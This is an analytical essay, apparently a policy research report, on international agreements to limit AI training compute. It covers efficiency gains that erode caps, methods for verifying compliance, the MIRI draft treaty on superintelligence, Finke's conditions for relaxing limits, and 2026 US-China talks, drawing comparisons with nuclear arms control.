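The sixfold figure is very uncertain, as Ho and colleagues acknowledge. Their estimates ranged from no improvement to fifty times a year, depending on which Llama family they used. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) looks at the models that reached each capability level with the least compute, and projects about 20 times in the following year. It also cites an earlier estimate of three times a year for 2012 to 2023. At the low end, Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using the public methods and data of each year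 from 2019 to 2025. Over that period, they found gains of 12 times from data and 3.7 times from model design, or about 1.9 times a year combined.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Cap after one year | Cap after five years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9 times | 5.3 × 10²⁵ | about 4 × 10²⁴ |
| 3 times | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 4.1 × 10²³ |
| 6 times | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 1.3 × 10²² |
| 20 times | 5 × 10²⁴ | 3.1 × 10¹⁹ |

A real agreement would probably slow these gains. Researchers need compute to test new methods, so a treaty that limited large experiments would limit discoveries. Many methods also work well only at large scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives the hypothetical example of a technique that multiplies efficiency by 1.1 in a run of 10²⁰ operations but by four in one of 10²⁵. The calculation above assumes that methods developed for the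 largest runs work equally well in runs thousands of times smaller. Ho and colleagues made the same assumption for lack of data. Patel and Han found their slower rate in runs of up to 10¹⁹ operations, which fits Davidson's point, though they tested only published methods and only the first stage of training. Small models also often improve by learning from the answers of larger ones (distillation), and a cap would stop the supply of larger ones.

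Other pressures could speed up efficiency gains. A cap on operations would make efficiency the main way to compete, just as the 1922 battleship limits made cruisers the main outlet for naval spending. McCandlish also expects progress to speed up as AI systems do more of the research on algorithms. Even if efficiency improved by only 1.9 times a year, the slowest rate in the table, a fixed cap would be about 24 times too high after five years.

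### When leading models need less than the cap

The cap might also be too high from the start. McCandlish said that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the state of the art, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and some took far fewer. A treaty that capped runs at that level would have allowed those models.

backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, called this "really bad news" for agreements that depend on monitoring compute, because such agreements assume that nobody can build a dangerous model on the chips that escape monitoring. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that McCandlish's statement covers most of the year's models and not necessarily the largest. He guesses that the strongest Claude models took about 3 × 10²⁶ operations, and that even with newer methods matching them would still take about 10²⁶.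 If so, a cap somewhat below that figure could still catch the most capable models, at least for a while.

Anthropic has recommended since June that American rules for large developers start at 10²⁵ operations. It expects the change to affect it more than most developers because it thinks it trains models more efficiently than its rivals. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected that such a threshold would burden smaller companies, and put the leading models at around 10²⁷ operations, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). A lower threshold means more companies to monitor, and an international agreement would also have to choose where to set its threshold.

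The cost of training a model is no more stable a barrier than the number of operations it takes. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that a dollar buys about 1.3 times as much computing power each year, in addition to the gains from better methods. It concludes that monitoring would have to start with a large share of the world's compute or keep expanding. The total to be monitored is also growing, and Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts the growth in AI computing capacity at 2.6 times in a year. If the compute needed to train a given model also fell to a sixth in that year, the world's chips could train about sixteen times as many copies of it as a year before.

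### Ways of checking, and how far each has got

The methods for checking an AI agreement resemble those of nuclear arms control, but states have not used any of them to enforce a limit on AI.

| Method | What it could show | Where it stands in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and power data | Where large data centres are and roughly how big they are | Outside researchers already use them |
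| Chip tracking | Who owns the chips and where they are | Researchers estimate totals from sales; an international register is a proposal |
| Company audits | How a company divides its compute | Outside evaluators have had voluntary access; routine audits are a proposal |
| Foreign site inspection | Whether records match the equipment in the building | Proposal |
| On-chip mechanisms | What a chip has computed, without revealing the details | Researchers have tested parts of the idea on narrow tasks |

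Satellite and power data are the closest equivalent to the national technical means used to verify arms control treaties. They can reveal a large site, but a data centre training a forbidden model looks much like one serving customers.

Chip tracking works best if it starts at the factory, before the chips are dispersed. One idea for tracking them afterwards is to have each chip answer a signal from a server in a known place. Since no signal travels faster than light, an answer within ten milliseconds proves that the chip is within 1,500 kilometres of the server. This method could show that a chip had left the country, but not what it was being used for.

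Audits check what the chips are used for. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that companies log every job, recording how long it ran, who started it, which model and data it used, and whether it was for research or customer service. An independent auditor would check the log, and the company would publish the totals. They argue that companies could cheat the basic version. They estimate that extra measures could limit the error to about 6%, though nobody has built such a system.

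The closest existing practice is voluntary access, like METR's. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the company plans to embed evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk teams. Such access tests whether outsiders can understand what they see, but not whether they could catch a government that was hiding something.

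On-chip mechanisms would address the trade-off between verification and secrecy. A chip would sign a tamper-evident record of its work, and cryptography would let an inspector confirm that the work stayed within the limit without seeing the model or the data. Daley reports that researchers have shown how to measure and reduce leaks of extra information in six narrow verification tasks. He says it is still "conjecture" whether such a system could resist a hostile state.

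Whichever of these methods inspectors use, they need to detect a forbidden training run before the state has finished and copied the model, because after that it is too late to stop the run. A monthly check would catch the ninety-day run in the example, but a state that used four times as many chips would finish in about three weeks, possibly between checks. Daley therefore wants monitoring during training, quick procedures for challenging suspicious activity and penalties agreed in advance.

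A group of scientists spent two decades developing and testing the verification methods that went into the nuclear test-ban treaty, but AI may advance too quickly to allow that long. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's loss measure has improved about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of capability.

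### How many parties, and how far apart

Agreements with few parties are easier to negotiate and monitor. The number is still small in AI, where the United States and China lead and only a few companies train the most capable models. But those companies' models are close in capability. In late 2025, Ho and colleagues placed the ten best models within about 0.2 points of one another on a scale where the leaders gained 0.55 points a year. That gap is roughly four months of progress, so a company that paused could lose its position within a few months.

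Daley notes that an agreement between Washington and Beijing would also need the cooperation of other countries that host chips and cloud services. The number of parties that need to cooperate grows as training takes less compute. According to *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), the compute needed to match a landmark image-recognition system fell by 97.7% between 2012 and 2019. If language models follow the same path, states and firms that matter little today could train models as capable as today's best within a few years.

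American companies make the strongest public models. The best openly released models are Chinese and some months behind. The gap between unreleased models is harder to judge because outsiders rarely learn what those models can do. A small gap makes it harder for the leading country to feel safe under a cap, because a little cheating could erase its lead, but it also makes the cap look less unfair to the country behind. The gap was wide in 1946, when the Baruch Plan proposed putting nuclear technology under an international body while only the United States had the bomb. Hatz cites Boudreaux and colleagues, who conclude that the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to lock in American dominance.

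The gap also depends partly on what the leader does. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, argue that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too, because they would have weaker American models to learn from and weaker technology to steal. josefely (2026), in *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?*, takes the more common view that a one-sided slowdown doesn't work. Lifland and colleagues' argument is strongest while Chinese firms depend heavily on American models, but nobody has measured how dependent they are.

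### What a state could win by breaking out

In Coe and Vaynman's model, the temptation to cheat grows with the value of the weapon and the chance of getting it before the other side can react. For AI, that value might be enormous, because if AI systems can do most of the work of building better ones, a lead of a few months could grow until no rival can close it.

The evidence for this is unsettled. The acceleration in 2026 is consistent with it, and Davidson thinks the dependence of algorithms on scale would slow progress only slightly. Phil Trammell is more sceptical. In a July 2026 report summarised in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, he argues that even with millions of automated researchers, progress may be limited by how well they can divide up the work and combine the results.

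States' beliefs about what they would gain from an AI lead matter as much as the actual gain. Daley thinks monitoring is most plausible if neither side is sure that a temporary lead would last. A state that expected its lead to become permanent would have little reason to warn its rival about its training runs, though the rival would welcome the warning. An agreement that both sides had kept could therefore collapse if either became confident of a lasting lead, as it can after a shift in military power.

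### Is nuclear arms control a fair comparison?

Critics of comparing AI to nuclear weapons say that nuclear weapons are a narrow class of weapon, while AI has uses throughout the economy. They add that private companies are building AI, whereas governments built the bomb. They also argue that software is harder to detect than uranium and changes faster, and that no event like the bombing of Hiroshima has brought governments to agree on the danger of AI. Hatz finds these objections throughout the literature, especially in response to proposals for an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency.

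Defenders of the nuclear comparison accept most of these differences. Fujimoto and Benz list private development, digital form and speed among them, but still prefer the comparison because it provides the longest record of hostile superpowers learning to check on each other. Hatz argues that the comparison can be useful even where it fails, because nuclear strategy gives analysts a language for discussing rivalry and because they learn something by finding that a nuclear method wouldn't work for AI. McNamara thinks governments could learn to stigmatise dangerous AI as they stigmatised the spread of nuclear weapons, but he expects the stigma to come under more pressure because AI is easier to copy.

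Mutual vulnerability matters more than any of these points for how long agreements last. By the late 1960s each superpower could destroy the other even after being attacked first, so extra weapons added little. The ABM Treaty was meant to preserve this mutual vulnerability. According to Hatz, Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the NPT became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop the bomb from spreading. They doubt that the major powers will reach a similar agreement on AI until they share an idea of what stability would look like. Daley similarly objects that the leader has no reason to accept parity in a race that might end in a lasting monopoly.

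Hendrycks and colleagues proposed in 2025 that states could deter one another from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage each other's AI projects, an arrangement they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. This requires the projects to be vulnerable, whereas the nuclear stalemate rested on submarines and silos that neither side could reliably destroy. The threat is fairly believable while the projects need large data centres, which are fixed and hard to hide. It would be less believable if a few chips in an unknown building could do the same work.

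Not every lasting nuclear agreement depended on mutual vulnerability. Most members of the NPT never had nuclear weapons, and many joined because of American protection or pressure. Similarly, a group of countries that controlled the supply of AI chips might restrain smaller states without a stalemate between the leading AI powers, but it would do much less to restrain those powers.

Daley places large-scale computing somewhere between missile silos, which outsiders can see and recognise, and biotechnology, which they mostly can't. Efficiency gains make it more like biotechnology. An agreement something like SALT is possible when a training run fills a giant data centre, but if a run fits in a small laboratory, inspectors would face the same problem that defeated them in the biological weapons talks.

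## What terms have been proposed for AI agreements, and would they last?

The most detailed plan for an AI agreement aims to stop progress before dangerous training runs become small enough to hide. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research group, drafted its full text of fifteen articles, with notes on each, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They fear that superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task, could cause human extinction if companies build it with anything like today's methods. Their agreement would halt work towards it, for decades if necessary, while letting people keep using existing AI.

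### The draft agreement on superintelligence

The United States and China would lead a coalition open to every country. They would be the first members of an Executive Council, which could act only by consensus. A technical body would run the agreement day to day, and either government could veto its decisions.

| Activity | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Training runs above 10²⁴ operations | Banned |
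| Further training of an existing model above 10²³ operations | Banned |
| Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations | Allowed if American and Chinese inspectors on site approve, using listed methods only |
| Smaller training runs | No approval needed |
| Clusters with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (about $500,000 in 2025) | Allowed only at declared, monitored sites |

The technical body could make exceptions for safe uses such as medical technology. The ban starts at 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the 10²⁶ in California's law, and between 50 and 100 models had passed that level by mid-2025. Sixteen H100s, the most that anyone could run unmonitored, perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, so they would need two years at full speed to reach 10²⁴.

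The draft also restricts research that would make general-purpose models much cheaper to train, allow training across scattered sites or improve AI chips. Scher and colleagues call this regrettable but necessary. They assume that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, so without the restriction inspectors would eventually have to monitor home computers. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, keep track of where they work and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ roughly 5,000 technical staff, which makes this monitoring more practical.

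Members would also have to protect whistleblowers and offer them asylum. The Soviet biological weapons programme shows why this could matter. It came to light after a scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989, when it had already been running for sixteen years (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024, *Governing dual-use technologies*).

Under the draft, inspecting a suspicious site requires the council's consensus, so the United States and China could each block inspections of their own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the accused state can't refuse such an inspection, and only a three-quarters vote of its 41-member council can stop one. But no member requested one in that convention's first quarter-century, so a stronger right to inspect may not change much. The draft relies more on the two governments' own intelligence agencies.

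If a country broke the rules, other members could impose sanctions and then, as a last resort, sabotage or bomb its data centres. Members would agree in advance not to retaliate against such attacks. The same threat would apply to countries that never joined and to those that left.

The agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues would have no end date. A member could leave on twelve months' notice, but during that year it would have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment. They suggest lifting the limits once safety researchers have a record of success over several years, experts agree that the methods work, and governments can control misuse. They concede that neither Washington nor Beijing was worried enough to sign in 2025, and they propose building up to the full agreement in stages, starting with transparency measures.

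### A plan for ending the limits

Most proposals say much more about imposing limits than about lifting them. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, takes a cap on training compute as given and asks what should trigger an increase. He assumes that NATO's members and China sign, while some countries with a modest ability to build advanced AI stay out. He judges each possible trigger, which he calls a relaxation condition, by four criteria, from most to least important:

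- **Accuracy:** it should be met only when the risks have really fallen, even if companies try to game it.
- **Preservation of sovereignty:** it should leave governments a way out if they change their minds.
- **Verifiability:** everyone should be able to tell whether it has been met.
- **Precedent:** similar conditions should have worked in earlier agreements.

| Relaxation condition | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
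|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Withdrawal over extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| A global AI development project | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Leaving the conditions to be set later | Not rated | High | Not rated | Medium |

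Preparedness covers safety research and society's readiness for AI's effects. It is the only condition that Finke rates high for accuracy, but he shows that it would be hard to measure. In one security test, people spent 3,000 hours attacking an AI system, and nobody got harmful answers to all ten test questions. When the developer opened the test to the public, several people succeeded within five days. A treaty that relied on the first result would have lifted its limits too early.

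Finke therefore recommends that the cap last five years, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for raising it. If the members couldn't agree on those conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. Any member could leave on four months' notice because of extraordinary events. He takes the idea of settling the details later from the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, which committed its members to research and led to the Montreal Protocol two years later. Unlike that convention, his plan would impose limits from the start.

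The ratings are Finke's own judgements. He would leave out the withdrawal clause if every capable country joined, partly because the Washington Naval Treaty was relatively successful. That treaty doesn't support his argument, because it had a withdrawal clause, which Japan used to end the limits.

### Lessons from other institutions

Wasil and colleagues studied the IAEA, the START treaties, the body that enforces the chemical weapons ban, the Wassenaar export-control group and the Biological Weapons Convention. They conclude that an AI agreement would need strong verification, protection for secrets, benefits for members and expert staff who can keep up with the technology. They also note how these institutions balance power. For example, 13 of the 35 seats on the IAEA's board go to countries with advanced nuclear technology, and the general membership elects the rest, taking regional balance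 into account.

They warn that such bodies usually depend on others for enforcement. The chemical weapons inspectors could suspend Syria's rights in their organisation after its chemical attacks, but Russia vetoed stronger action in the Security Council.

These case studies are about how institutions work, so they provide little evidence about which ones last. Two of the five institutions have survived without any inspections, so the lesson about verification has stronger support for compliance than for survival.

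The superintelligence draft's technical body could struggle to recruit staff who understand the newest training methods, because the agreement would ban much of the research that draws people to the field. An American report on nuclear control warned in 1946 that a body with only policing duties would have similar trouble attracting talented people.

### Coalitions and softer commitments

Tefera and colleagues propose negotiating a treaty on autonomous weapons without waiting for the great powers. These weapons choose and attack targets without a human decision. Their model is the Convention on Cluster Munitions, whose supporters agreed on the goal before negotiating, set a two-year deadline, allowed voting and included campaign groups. The convention attracted 111 states, although the United States, Russia and China stayed out. Tefera and colleagues think it has made using cluster munitions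 more embarrassing even for states that haven't joined.

That approach suits autonomous weapons better than superintelligence, because a ban on training very large models would have little effect without the two countries that train most of them. Members may also leave because they fear a country that never joined, as the recent withdrawals from the landmine treaty showed.

Other proposals don't need a treaty, such as the unilateral American slowdown that Lifland and colleagues favour and the audited compute logs that Dean and Larsen propose. A government could adopt or drop either plan quickly. Opponents want the United States to stay ahead, and they include the official in charge of talking to China.

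### What governments have agreed

In September 2026, after Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the United States and China announced a regular dialogue on AI risks and benefits and a channel for reporting AI incidents. They published nearly the same wording, except that the White House wrote "Super Intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI (ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026)). Wu (2026) reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, but the two sides also agreed to sign a memorandum on preventing military crises. In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue now existed but the two governments were still setting up the channel (Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026)).

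Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He also said that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Three days before the meeting, the US government had tightened China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. Neither side has explained how the military pledge will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). Trump and Xi are due to meet next in Miami in mid-December.

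None of this limits what either country may build. The incident channel could still last a long time because it is cheap and useful to both sides even when relations are bad, like the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963. Scher and colleagues also recommend a hotline between the two governments as one of the first steps. The military pledge may last simply because it requires little of either government. Neither has said that it wants machines to start wars, nobody has defined a "major" operation, and an outsider can't see whether a human really made a decision. The pledge resembles the 1899 ban on bombing from balloons, which was easy to accept while it required no sacrifice.

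Countries have also long discussed autonomous weapons under the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. In 2023 its members gave a group of experts until the end of 2026 to draft the elements of possible rules. In December 2024 the General Assembly voted 166 to 3 for further talks, with Russia voting against. But the convention's members decide by consensus, and Tefera and colleagues say that the states most active in developing these weapons are blocking binding rules.

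### Duration

New START expired without either government having to end it, which is an argument for the unlimited term in the superintelligence draft. Finke's plan has the same weakness, because a government that wanted to be free of the cap could reject both the conditions for raising it and the two-year extension.

An agreement can be more likely to survive if it continues by default than if governments must renew it. Suppose two governments each have an independent 70% chance of still wanting the limits after five years. If both must agree to continue, the agreement has a 49% chance of surviving. If it instead continues until one publicly leaves, and half of the governments that want to leave would stay to avoid blame, each has an 85% chance of staying and the agreement has a 72% chance of surviving.

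Finke could reply that governments may sign a temporary agreement when they would refuse a permanent one. The NPT began with a fixed term, which supports this argument. But its members could decide on extension by majority, and a majority vote can't resolve a disagreement between two governments. Finke also warns that companies could use the years before a fixed term expires to prepare to race, which would make the end of the agreement more dangerous than its beginning.

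### Notice and exit

Finke chose four months' notice because the fastest construction of a large data centre so far took about that long. If a country outside the agreement started building one and then trained a model for ninety days, it would finish in month seven. A member that gave notice when construction began would be free to respond in month four under Finke's terms, but not until month twelve under the superintelligence draft, by which time it would also have given up its chips. Scher and colleagues want members to stop the outsider rather than race it.

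A short notice period protects a member against outsiders but gives it little time to react if another member withdraws. If the United States or China left, the other would have only four months to persuade it to return or to catch up. Longer notice can help when the emergency that prompts a withdrawal is temporary, as it did with the Rush-Bagot limits in 1865. It didn't save the ABM or INF treaties, because the United States had firmly decided to leave.

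The requirement to disable chips before leaving is probably the least realistic term in the draft. A small country might comply under pressure, but the United States or China would more likely suspend the agreement, as Russia did with New START, or ignore it. The requirement would also make governments more reluctant to join. Scher and colleagues answer that an easy exit would let one country start a race that endangers everyone. They admit that sanctions didn't stop North Korea after it left the NPT. They also mention stronger measures, such as switches that would let each side shut down the other's chips, but neither military seems likely to accept those.

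### Changing the limits

In the draft, the head of the technical body could lower the caps immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless both council members approved it. If training kept getting more efficient, the limits would therefore become weaker unless both members agreed to lower the caps. At the threefold yearly gain that the draft's designers assume, the unmonitored cluster of sixteen chips that now needs two years to train a banned model would need eight months a year later, and less than three months the year after that.

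The designers propose to stop those gains by restricting research. No earlier agreement has restrained a whole field of civilian research, and the designers think inspectors would find small teams working on theory the hardest to detect. An alternative would be to lower the cap automatically each year unless both governments agreed to keep it. The Montreal Protocol's adjustments are a partial precedent, but they were backed by consensus, and safe substitutes were available.

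Finke considers raising the cap but includes no way to lower it, though he acknowledges that AI would keep improving under a fixed cap. After five years of efficiency gains, the cap would already allow more capable AI than when it was set, and the new organisation would be deciding whether to raise it.

Another gap is that the draft mainly restricts training, because in 2025 Scher and colleagues thought that running existing models couldn't do much to advance AI research. They warned that an agreement signed after that changed would need much more intrusive checks. By October 2026, METR was measuring how much AI had sped up Anthropic's research, so the designers would probably have to rewrite this part.

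### Countries outside the agreement

Under the draft, countries outside the agreement would lose access to AI chips and face sanctions or attack if they tried to build superintelligence. The Montreal Protocol's trade limits and the superpowers' joint pressure on South Africa in 1977 suggest that the milder measures can work when the leading powers cooperate. Chips suit trade limits because few companies make them.

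Military force has a much worse record. Scher and colleagues cite the American and British bombing of Iraq in 1998 and the strikes on Iran in June 2025 as precedents. Inspectors didn't return to Iraq for nearly four years after the bombing, and they still haven't entered the Iranian sites. In both cases the attackers destroyed equipment and lost much of their ability to see what remained. A bombed data centre is harder to replace secretly than a set of centrifuges, though, as long as training needs large data centres.

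Between two nuclear powers, the promise not to retaliate would mean little once American missiles had hit a Chinese data centre, or Chinese missiles an American one. Among its strongest members, the draft therefore depends, as SALT did, on both sides preferring the agreement to a race.

### Approval at home

Neither the draft nor Finke's plan settles whether an American president should seek the Senate's consent. Nyarko found that treaties outlast executive agreements, which is a reason to seek it, but he had little evidence from arms control. The Senate might also refuse, as it did with the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty.

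An ordinary law may matter more for AI. Scher and colleagues point out that the United States carried out the Chemical Weapons Convention through a 1998 act of Congress that binds private companies. If Congress wrote the compute cap into such a law, a president who left the agreement would still have to persuade Congress to repeal the law. That would make American restraint more durable, but China's leaders would face no similar obstacle.

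American courts could also weaken an AI agreement. In 1979 the government sued a magazine, *The Progressive*, to stop it publishing an article about how hydrogen bombs work, then dropped the case. The Supreme Court has therefore never decided whether the government can treat such ideas as secret from the moment someone thinks of them. A ban on publishing AI research would raise the same free speech question, and if the government lost, the United States might be unable to enforce the ban it had promised.

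### Benefits for members

Under the draft, only members could run large numbers of AI chips, a rule Scher and colleagues compare to the IAEA's safeguards. Benefits for members, such as the Montreal Protocol's fund, have helped other agreements grow.

But these benefits are worth least to the United States and China, the countries whose participation matters most. Both already have chips and models to run on them, so access to supervised AI is no reward, and they would gain only each other's restraint. Scher and colleagues think this is enough, because a government that believes there is even a 10% chance of human extinction should see that it could win the race and still be destroyed. Two governments that believed this would have little reason to cheat, but if one stopped believing it, no fund or trade preference would be likely to keep it in the agreement.

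### Would a lasting agreement be a good thing?

A durable agreement could lock in a cap that is too strict, and the world would then forgo better medicines and faster growth for as long as the agreement lasted. Under the superintelligence draft, both governments have to agree to loosen the limits, so either one could refuse for reasons unrelated to safety, such as holding back a rival that would gain more from progress.

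Whaling shows how a temporary pause can persist. When the International Whaling Commission voted in 1982 to suspend commercial hunting, it planned to review the decision by 1990. Its scientists developed a cautious method for setting safe catch limits, which the commission accepted in 1994. The suspension is still in force because many members oppose whaling for other reasons. An AI pause that depends on experts certifying that progress is safe could likewise continue after they have done so. Finke recognizes this danger and notes that an opponent of AI might even cause incidents to keep the limits in place.

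Scher and colleagues think ending a pause too early is worse than ending it too late, since the world could recover from an overlong pause but not from extinction. That argument is strong if the risk of extinction is anywhere near as high as they believe, but weaker if the risk is small, because people would meanwhile die of diseases that better AI might have helped to cure.

The second form of the objection is that the agreement would give two governments too much power. They could amend it for every member without a wider vote, decide which AI research is legal everywhere, and call for sanctions on countries that disagreed. Scher and colleagues admit that a government could abuse the monitoring of chips and researchers. They reply that the present course is more dangerous, because a company that built an obedient superintelligence might leave perhaps one to ten people in control of the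 most powerful technology ever made.

This is a good reason to prefer their agreement to an uncontrolled race, but not to give two governments a permanent veto. Adding elected seats like those on the IAEA's board would spread control and make it harder for Washington and Beijing to use the limits against everyone else. It would also slow decisions, which is why Scher and colleagues kept the council small. Judging by the NPT, smaller countries' resentment might not end such an agreement, even if it were justified.
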